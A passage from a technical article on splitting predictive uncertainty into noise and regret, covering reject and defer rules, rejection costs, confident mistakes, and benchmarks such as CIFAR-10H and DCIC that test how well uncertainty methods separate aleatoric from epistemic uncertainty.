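It does this by accepting every input where the bracket is negative and rejecting every input where it is positive. Since T* = A* + E*, an input is acceptable when ν_r A* + (ν_r + ν_γ) E* is below 1. Dividing by 2ν_r + ν_γ makes the weights add up to one, and gives

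λ = (ν_r + ν_γ) / (2ν_r + ν_γ)

If the regret limit is slack, ν_γ is zero and λ is 1/2, so the ranking is the same as ranking by T*. If the risk limit is slack, λ is 1 and the ranking depends only on E*. The weight on noise can never exceed the weight on regret, because regret counts towards both limits and noise counts only towards the risk limit.

Paplhám and colleagues prove that minimising risk and minimising regret at a required coverage lead to the same family of policies. Their theorem assumes that ties in the score have probability zero. That assumption fails under 0/1 loss, because the true regret is zero wherever the guess is the best one. The best policy may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

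They give an example with two photographs, scored by log loss. The first is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the classifier's forecast matches, so this photograph has noise of 0.69 nats and zero regret. The second certainly shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%, so it has zero noise and regret of 0.60 nats. Ranking by risk rejects the first photograph before the second, while ranking by regret reverses the order. The order switches at a λ of about 0.54, so here even a mild limit on regret may change which photograph to reject.

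In another of their examples, a one-dimensional regression with a known truth, they rejected the 20% of inputs with the highest risk and, separately, the 20% with the highest regret. The high-risk inputs lay mostly where the noise was large, and the high-regret inputs lay mostly where the fitted curve was wrong. The two groups shared only about two fifths of their inputs.

The weight λ also has a meaning in terms of costs. Suppose a rejected case goes to someone who knows θ with probability q, for a fee of δ, and otherwise the forecaster drops it at a cost of ε. The expected cost of rejecting is q(A + δ) + (1 − q)ε, so rejecting is cheaper when

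(1 − q) A + E > qδ + (1 − q) ε

This is a weighted sum with λ = 1/(2 − q). If half of the rejected cases reach an expert, λ is 2/3.

A forecaster who can choose between dropping and referring each case should do better with the three-way comparison than with the combined score. The three-way comparison accepts an input only if T ≤ ε and E ≤ δ, and no single threshold on a weighted sum reproduces those two conditions. The combined score suits a system with one way of rejecting and limits on its average performance. With real models, the forecaster must also use estimates of A* and E*, and Paplhám and colleagues examine how much this worsens the results in a benchmark on images with repeated human labels.

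### Setting ε and δ

A rejection cost must be in the same unit as the loss. This is easy if both are sums of money, but hard if the loss counts wrong diagnoses and abstaining takes a radiologist's time. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare the cost-based approach with two that don't need a cost. One maximises coverage under a limit on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk at a fixed coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy, so a forecaster can start from whichever number is easiest to justify and derive the threshold from it.

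The limit on average risk and the threshold ε are different numbers, though. Suppose T is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 across inputs. To keep the average risk on accepted inputs at 0.1, the forecaster should set ε to 0.2, which gives 40% coverage. Setting ε to 0.1 would halve the coverage.

A target for the share of cases to review also implies a loss for each review, given by the threshold. If the same clinic has enough doctors to review only 10% of its cases, it will send them the cases with T above 0.45. The clinic is then treating a review as nearly half as bad as a wrong diagnosis. If a review is actually much less bad than that, the clinic should hire more reviewers.

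The fee δ is often a real price. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tests a system that can use its own forecast or consult another forecaster for a fee, and varies the fee on the Jena weather data. With a fee of 0.8, in units of squared error, the system consulted on 60.6% of rounds and had an average loss of 3.078, including fees. The best competing method averaged 3.290. With a fee of 6.4, the system did no better than never consulting, which averaged 4.183, while always consulting averaged 8.898. Without the fee, always consulting would have averaged about 2.5, so the outside forecasts reduced the loss by about 1.7 per round on average. When the fee is near that size, it matters a great deal to know on which rounds the reduction is larger.

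A threshold on T is easier to check than a threshold on E. The forecaster can measure the average loss on accepted inputs in held-out data and adjust ε until that loss is acceptable. The forecaster can't measure regret this way, because a single outcome per input doesn't show whether a high loss came from a poor forecast or from chance. To set δ, the forecaster has to trust the model's E or collect several outcomes for the same input.

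### Experts who do not know θ

Real experts don't know θ. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, which compares the model's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. In the three-way choice, the expert's expected loss replaces A.

That loss is higher than A if the expert is also unsure of θ. It can be lower if the expert has information that x leaves out, as when a doctor examines a patient and the model has only a scan. Suppose the doctor is wrong 10% of the time at all three inputs. With a fee of 0.2, a referral has an expected loss of 0.3, so the forecaster should refer inputs 1 and 2, even though input 1 has no epistemic uncertainty, and predict on input 3. If the doctor is wrong 20% of the time, the expected loss is 0.4 and the forecaster should never refer. In both cases, E alone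 doesn't determine whether to refer.

A forecaster can also treat an expert's answer as evidence to combine with the model's forecast. At input 2, suppose the expert says which of the two values of θ is right, and is correct with probability s. A forecaster who follows this advice will be wrong about the outcome with probability 0.9 − 0.8s. If s is 0.8, that probability is 0.26, and adding the fee of 0.2 gives 0.46, which is worse than abstaining. The advice is worth the fee only if the expert is right more than about 94% of the time. E is calculated for s = 1, so here it is only an upper limit on the value of the advice.

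An inaccurate expert can still be worth consulting if its bias can be corrected. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Say it is 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors of variance 1. Its mean squared error is 10, or 1 after subtracting the bias. If the forecaster's own mean squared error is 5 and the fee for consulting the model is 2, the total loss is 12 with the raw answer and 3 with the corrected one.

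The forecaster has to learn the correction from the answers it has requested. While the correction is still rough, the expert seems less useful than it will be later. A system that judges by past losses may then stop asking and never collect the data that would improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues bound the loss caused by the unfinished correction and make the system favour queries whose value is still uncertain. On four test streams, their system had a lower total loss, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, it learned the true outcome after every round, even when it had asked no one, and many real forecasters don't get that feedback.

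Sometimes the expert needs information too. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as a retrieved document, before seeing the advice. For each expert, it finds the source with the lowest expected loss plus fee, with no source as one of the options. It then adds each expert's own fee and picks the expert with the lowest total. An expert who does badly alone may be the best choice when given the right document.

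Lin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models that act over many steps, using tools and earlier results. They argue that the forecaster needs to know whether stepping in now would change the result, because a high chance of eventual failure isn't by itself a reason to stop and ask. As before, this means comparing the expected loss if the system carries on with the expected loss after an intervention.

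Acquiring a label for the training set differs from referring a case because the label may improve predictions at many other inputs. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best single label to acquire is the one that most reduces the average regret over all future inputs after retraining. An input with a large regret may be so rare that reducing its regret barely changes this average. Comparing E with δ at a single input is therefore the wrong test for acquiring a training label. It undervalues the label by ignoring the benefit to other inputs, and overvalues it by assuming that one label would reveal θ.

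### Confident mistakes

All these rules share a weakness. A model that is confidently wrong has a low T and a low E, so the forecaster predicts.

Suppose a model is almost certain that the probability of "yes" at some input is 0.95, when the true probability is 0.3. Under 0/1 loss, T is 0.05 and E is about zero. With the values used above, the forecaster calculates an expected loss of 0.05 for predicting, 0.35 for abstaining and 0.25 for referring, so it guesses "yes" and is wrong 70% of the time. Lowering ε wouldn't help much, because the forecaster would abstain at this input only if ε were below 0.05, and it would then also abstain wherever the model is less than 95% sure.

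The rules also tend to accept inputs whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the true risk is 0.2 at every input, but the model estimates 0.1 at a random half of them and 0.3 at the rest, so its estimates are right on average. If the loss for abstaining is 0.15, the forecaster accepts the inputs with an estimate of 0.1 and expects a selective risk of 0.1, but the actual selective risk is 0.2. Abstaining everywhere would have been better. An exact posterior from the right prior avoids this problem on average, because the inputs it estimates at 0.1 have an average risk of 0.1. This isn't guaranteed for approximate posteriors or misspecified models.

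*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Separate thresholds help when the errors differ systematically between categories. Suppose forecasts of 90% "healthy" are right 80% of the time, while forecasts of 90% "ill" are right 95% of the time. With a loss of 0.15 for abstaining, a single threshold accepts both. Held-back data would show that "healthy" needs a stricter threshold. Separate thresholds don't help with a confident mistake that looks just like the correct forecasts in its category.

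Another safeguard is to reject inputs that are too unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which applies in regions where the model can't recover the right answer, either because outcomes there are random or because the truth lies outside the family of models. A novelty check can run before the model sees the case, so it doesn't inherit the model's errors. A rule based on T or E does, because T and E are computed from the model's forecasts.

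For the earlier straight line, fitted to observations of y = x² at −1 and 1, a filter would reject x = 5, where the true regret was about 580, because that input is far from the data. It would probably accept x = 0, which is between the two groups of observations, although the true regret there is 0.83 and the model's E is 0.09.

Misspecification can do more harm to a rule that uses E than to one that uses T. In an earlier example, a model gave a shared probability of one half to two inputs whose real probabilities of "yes" were 10% and 90%. Under 0/1 loss, its T is 0.5 and its E is zero. With the losses in the three-way example, the forecaster abstains and incurs a loss of 0.35. Someone who knew the real probabilities would have reduced the loss from a referral to 0.3, so the mistake adds only 0.05. A forecaster who used the epistemic rule alone would have guessed, with an expected loss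 of 0.5. Paplhám and colleagues measure regret against the real distribution of outcomes, so their tests count this kind of error, although no posterior over the wrong family of models can reveal it.

The forecaster can detect confident mistakes by checking a random sample of accepted cases, whatever their T. If each check adds a loss of 0.2 and the forecaster checks 2% of accepted cases, the average loss per accepted case rises by 0.004. Among 300 checked cases with an average T of 0.05, the model predicts about 15 errors. Finding 30 errors would be strong evidence that the forecaster is accepting cases it should not, though identifying those cases would take more checks.

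## Testing the estimates against repeated labels

Checking accepted cases against their outcomes can show that a model underestimates its total risk, but not how much of the loss was regret. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the label is "cat", for a log loss of 0.74 bits. The label could come from a photograph that everyone would call a cat, in which case the whole loss is regret, because a perfect forecaster would have lost nothing. It could also come from a photograph that only 60% of people would call a cat, in which case the forecast was perfect and the regret is zero.

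Averaging over many photographs doesn't help, because noise shows up only as variation between several outcomes for the same input. Under squared loss, two independent labels per input are enough to estimate the average regret. Let q be the forecast probability of "yes", p the real probability, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then

average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) = (q − p)²

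This average is the true regret, (q − p)². If y₂ is just a copy of y₁, the average becomes (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is regret plus noise. The product is a very rough estimate of the regret at any single input, so comparing inputs takes many more labels.

### Datasets with many labels per item

Paplhám and colleagues use datasets in which many people labelled the same item, and treat the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution p*. The main dataset is CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 45 of 50 people say "cat" and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. Its regret is zero under 0/1 loss because "cat" is still the best guess.

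They add eight smaller image collections from the DCIC suite, covering subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy. They also add APPA-REAL, in which several people guess the age of each photographed face. They score the image classifiers by log loss, the Brier score and 0/1 loss, and the age predictors by absolute error. They train the CIFAR-10 networks on one label per image. For DCIC and APPA-REAL, they train one set of networks on the share of people who gave each answer and another on a single label per image.

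### Risk-coverage and regret-coverage curves

An uncertainty score ranks the inputs in the order to accept them. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at each level of coverage, and the *regret-coverage curve* does the same for selective regret. A smaller area under either curve is better.

Take four inputs with known noise and regret:

| Input | Noise A* | Regret E* | Risk T* |
|---|---|---|---|
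| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose a model's score ranks four inputs in the order a, b, c, d for acceptance. The selective regret is 0.1 after accepting one input, 0.05 after two, 0.1 after three and 0.2 after all four, so the area, which is the average of these, is 0.1125. The order b, a, c, d gives the smallest area, 0.0875. A random order has an expected regret of 0.2 at every coverage.

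The raw area depends on how good the forecasts are as well as on the order. To isolate the order, the *normalised area* rescales the result so that the best order gets 0 and a random one gets 1:

normalised area = (area − best area) / (random area − best area)

For the model's order this is 0.025/0.1125, or 0.22. The same calculation for risk uses the best order for risk, which is a, c, b, d.

| Order of acceptance | Risk area | Normalised | Regret area | Normalised |
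|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (the model) | 0.327 | 0.20 | 0.1125 | 0.22 |
| a, c, b, d (true risk) | 0.302 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.44 |
| b, a, c, d (true regret) | 0.402 | 0.81 | 0.0875 | 0 |
| Random | 0.425 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Here a perfect estimate of regret would do badly at selective prediction, because it accepts the noisy input b first. Scores above 1 can also occur and mean that the order is worse than random.

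### Fourteen methods on four tasks

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods. Six of them sample networks or weights around one trained solution: dropout at two rates, DropConnect (which switches off connections instead of units), a last-layer Laplace approximation, a variational network, and SWAG, which samples weights using snapshots from late in training. Three are ensembles, one with separate networks and two that share parts to reduce computation. The other five are single networks. SNGP and DDU are designed to be less certain far from the training data, and Evidential, PostNet and NatPN output a second-order distribution directly.

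The researchers used each method's epistemic estimate for four tasks: ordering inputs by regret, selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning. For out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10, the "near" images came from CIFAR-100 and the "far" images came from collections of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. In active learning, each method started with 1,000 labelled images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Its score was the average accuracy of the retrained networks.

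The table shows how closely the ranking of methods by regret agreed with the other rankings. The loss is log loss for CIFAR-10H and DCIC and absolute error for APPA-REAL. The last row compares regret rankings from two training runs with different random seeds. The DCIC column gives medians and leaves out three collections whose regret rankings varied too much between seeds.

| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
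|---|---|---|---|
| Near out-of-distribution detection | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Far out-of-distribution detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, with another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With only fourteen methods, a rank correlation below about 0.53 can't be told apart from zero, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.04 isn't meaningful, but the gap between those values and 0.96 is real. Unstable training doesn't explain the low agreement, because two seeds gave nearly the same regret ranking.

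These are the CIFAR-10H results for six of the methods, again under log loss:

| Method | Normalised regret area | Raw regret area (nats) | Near detection (AUROC) | Active learning accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.153 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.807 | 0.903 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.900 |
| Variational | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.831 | 0.623 | 0.891 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.899 | 0.673 | 0.952 |
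| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.136 | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.959 |
| NatPN | 1.858 | 0.514 | 0.256 | 0.725 | 0.947 |

The deep ensemble came first in near detection and active learning but only eighth of fourteen in ordering regret. The variational network came fourth in ordering regret and last in active learning, where it did much worse than choosing images at random (0.776). On DCIC, DDU was the best detector of unfamiliar images on average and fourteenth of fifteen at ordering regret. (DCIC had a fifteenth method, a second version of DropConnect.)

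The normalised area is a doubtful guide to which system to deploy. The evidential network ranks first by that measure because it orders its own regret well, but it has a lot of regret overall, and its raw regret area is six times the deep ensemble's. The raw area is the better measure for choosing a whole system, and rankings by the two measures correlate at only 0.54.

The regret ranking also depends on the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under any two of the three losses correlate at only 0.25 to 0.44. Under the Brier score and 0/1 loss, the regret ranking agrees somewhat better with out-of-distribution detection (0.22 to 0.53), but no better with active learning.

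### Why the tasks need different scores

Out-of-distribution detection means telling which of two sources an input came from. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this is the ratio of the input's probability density under the unfamiliar source to its density under the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on the outcome y or the loss. A sharp photograph of a dog from a new camera can have a high ratio and no regret, while a familiar kind of image that the network gets wrong has a low ratio and a large regret. More training data reduces the regret but doesn't change the ratio.

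As the previous section explained, the most useful labels in active learning are those that improve the network everywhere, so regret at one input is the wrong score for choosing them. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by selecting the images with the highest true regret. On the seven DCIC collections large enough for the test, networks trained on shares of answers reached accuracy within 3% of that from random choice. With one label per image, selecting by true regret did worse than random choice in every seed on six of the seven collections. Across both kinds of training, ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its forecast, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

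On the age data, by contrast, choosing faces by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods when the networks were trained on shares of answers. For ten of the methods, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total estimate did even better than choosing by true regret.

Another comparison covered 31 ways of choosing training images for the same CIFAR-10 network. Under log loss, methods that produced more accurate networks also tended to produce lower average regret (a rank correlation of 0.76), but accuracy was only weakly related to how well the epistemic estimate ranked images by regret (0.17). High accuracy in active learning is therefore weak evidence that a method's epistemic estimate identifies where the network is wrong.

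Selective prediction and the regret task have more in common, since their best scores are T* and E* respectively, and T* includes E*. They can still select different inputs. In the artificial regression problem from the previous section, the fifth of inputs with the highest risk barely overlapped with the fifths that were best for detection or for labelling.

### Why total and epistemic scores usually agree

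On CIFAR-10H, the true risk and the true regret order the test images almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.99. Overconfidence is a likely reason. Suppose a network gives its favourite of two categories 99% on every image, and the share of people who agree varies:

| People who agree | Noise A* (nats) | Regret E* (nats) | Risk T* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
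| 90% | 0.325 | 0.144 | 0.470 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.778 | 1.389 |

Noise and regret rise together because the network makes confident predictions on images that people label differently. Any score that identifies those images will do well at both tasks.

In this situation, an estimate's name does not reliably indicate what it is useful for. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the aleatoric estimate ordered the images by true regret better than the epistemic estimate for thirteen of the fourteen methods. Total uncertainty did at least as well as the epistemic estimate for all fourteen. Under 0/1 loss, the gap was very large for some methods. The deep ensemble's normalised regret area was 0.347 with its epistemic estimate and 0.066 with its total, because the 0/1 epistemic estimate is zero wherever all the members predict the same class.

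Training a network on the shares of answers instead of one label teaches it how much people disagree. On the DCIC collections with stable rankings, this lowered the median share of risk that was regret from 0.59 to 0.37 and the correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76.

The separation was clearest on Pig and Treeversity#6, where the correlations were 0.50 and 0.52. On Treeversity#6, the rankings of methods by selective prediction and by regret were nearly unrelated (0.25), although the regret ranking was stable across seeds (0.82). PostNet ranked first at selective prediction and eleventh at regret, while BatchEnsemble, one of the ensembles that need less compute, ranked seventh at selective prediction and first at regret. On Pig the two rankings still agreed fairly well (0.81).

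A good split should help most on these two collections. The best policies under joint limits on risk and regret use a weighted sum of true noise and true regret, so Paplhám and colleagues measured how close each method could get with a weighted sum of its own two estimates. Their measure, the *Pareto gap*, is 0 for a method that matches the best policies and 1 for a random order. The median gap was 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. Using both estimates made the gap only 4% smaller on Pig and 9% smaller on Treeversity#6 than using the best of the aleatoric, epistemic and total estimates alone. The researchers also chose the weights on the test images, which favours the methods, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller still.

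Current methods therefore gained little from the split even on the two collections where it could have helped, but two collections are few to generalize from. On most of the others, a single score is nearly best for every purpose, so they can't show whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well.

### Does a high correlation mean failure?

An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), used a different approach and reached a harsher conclusion. It compared nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Twelve of the methods give a second-order distribution, which allows total uncertainty to be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The two parts ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet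 and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The researchers took this as proof that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

They expected the objection that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty might really be correlated, since ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and a network should therefore know less about them. To measure this effect, they compared the entropy of human labels with the models' epistemic uncertainty under a related formula, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The uncertainty of an ordinary network and a measure of distance from the training images barely correlated (0.15). They concluded that correlations above 0.78 come from the formulas, not the data.

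Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true parts are also strongly correlated. They found a rank correlation between true noise and true regret of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on DCIC. Perfect estimates on CIFAR-10H would therefore fail a test that requires low correlation. The evidential network has the smallest Pareto gap on CIFAR-10H (0.064), even though its two estimates have a correlation of 0.999. DDU's estimates are less correlated (0.643), but its gap is larger (0.264).

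I think the reply's argument against using correlation as a test succeeds, but it doesn't show that the methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well. A correlation of 0.999 is higher than 0.87, and the DCIC figures are lower than the correlations on ImageNet, where Paplhám and colleagues ran no tests. The results on Pig and Treeversity#6 support the older conclusion with a better measure.

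Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the estimates directly with human disagreement on ImageNet. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels, so no method tracked the noise closely. Abstention was much easier, and nearly all the methods did about equally well at it, though only a few beat an ordinary network.

### A regression case without repeated labels

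Most forecasts of numbers have no repeated labels, since each outcome is observed only once. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, worked around this by starting with an artificial problem where they knew how the outcomes were generated. The outcome was x sin x + xz plus a little noise. If the model is given only x, the unknown z acts as noise, and the true noise variance averages 3.09.

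With 100 training points, a variational network's aleatoric part averaged 11.10, more than three times the true value, and its epistemic part averaged 0.44. The squared error of its mean forecast was 8.88, about 20 times the epistemic part. The sampled curves all missed the same peak, so they differed little from one another, and much of their shared error went into the aleatoric part. With 1,000 points, the aleatoric part was 3.27, and the squared error of the mean forecast (0.095) was below the epistemic part (0.12).

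Adding z to the models' inputs lowers the true noise to 0.09. The aleatoric estimate of a deep ensemble trained on 500 points dropped from 3.32 to 0.089. Adding input variables changes the noise itself, while adding records only improves the estimate of it.

Chen and Yu then tested the ensemble on a year of ten-minute records from one wind turbine. When they trained it on all the training records instead of a tenth of them, its epistemic part fell by more than a third, but its aleatoric part more than doubled. The forecasts also became more accurate. In the image tests by Wimmer and colleagues, by contrast, the aleatoric estimate mostly fell as data grew. Networks trained on few records probably fit them too closely, so the remaining errors, which they use to estimate the noise, are too small.

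The ensemble underestimated total uncertainty with a tenth of the records, when its predicted variance was 0.65 times its actual squared error, and overestimated it with all of them, when the ratio was 1.65. The turbine data can be used to check this total, but not to determine how much of the overestimate is aleatoric and how much is epistemic.

Adding current and recent wind speed to the power history lowered the ensemble's aleatoric part by about 63%. This slightly overstates the benefit for forecasting, because a model given the wind speed at the target time is estimating present power, not forecasting it. The epistemic part fell for the ensemble and the variational network but rose for DropConnect, even though DropConnect's forecasts also improved.

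### Limits of repeated labels

Human disagreement is only a proxy for noise. A small, blurred photograph shows one particular animal, but people may label it differently because they can't see it well. If 70% say "cat" and the animal is a cat, a forecast of 70% has zero regret as a prediction of what people will say, but not as a prediction of what the animal is. Similarly, the votes in APPA-REAL describe how old a face looks, not how old the person is. Careless answers also count as noise.

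Using few labels also inflates the estimated regret. If people are split evenly between two answers and the forecast is exactly right, the true regret is zero, but the squared distance between the forecast and the observed share still averages 0.005 with fifty labels and 0.05 with five. This error is largest where people disagree most, so small panels make noise and regret look more closely related than they are.

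The measured regret also includes error from an unsuitable model and from incomplete training. A method may therefore score badly because its model is wrong, even if it computes E correctly for that model. Limited data accounts for much of the regret. When Paplhám and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly chosen images, its average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images, with a different training recipe, still had 0.34, and the tests don't measure how much of that regret more data would remove. The full regret is still the relevant quantity for deciding whether to rely on the forecast.

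The rankings may not hold on other data. Paplhám and colleagues used one network design per dataset and three to five seeds. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on nine of their thirteen tasks, the method rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.
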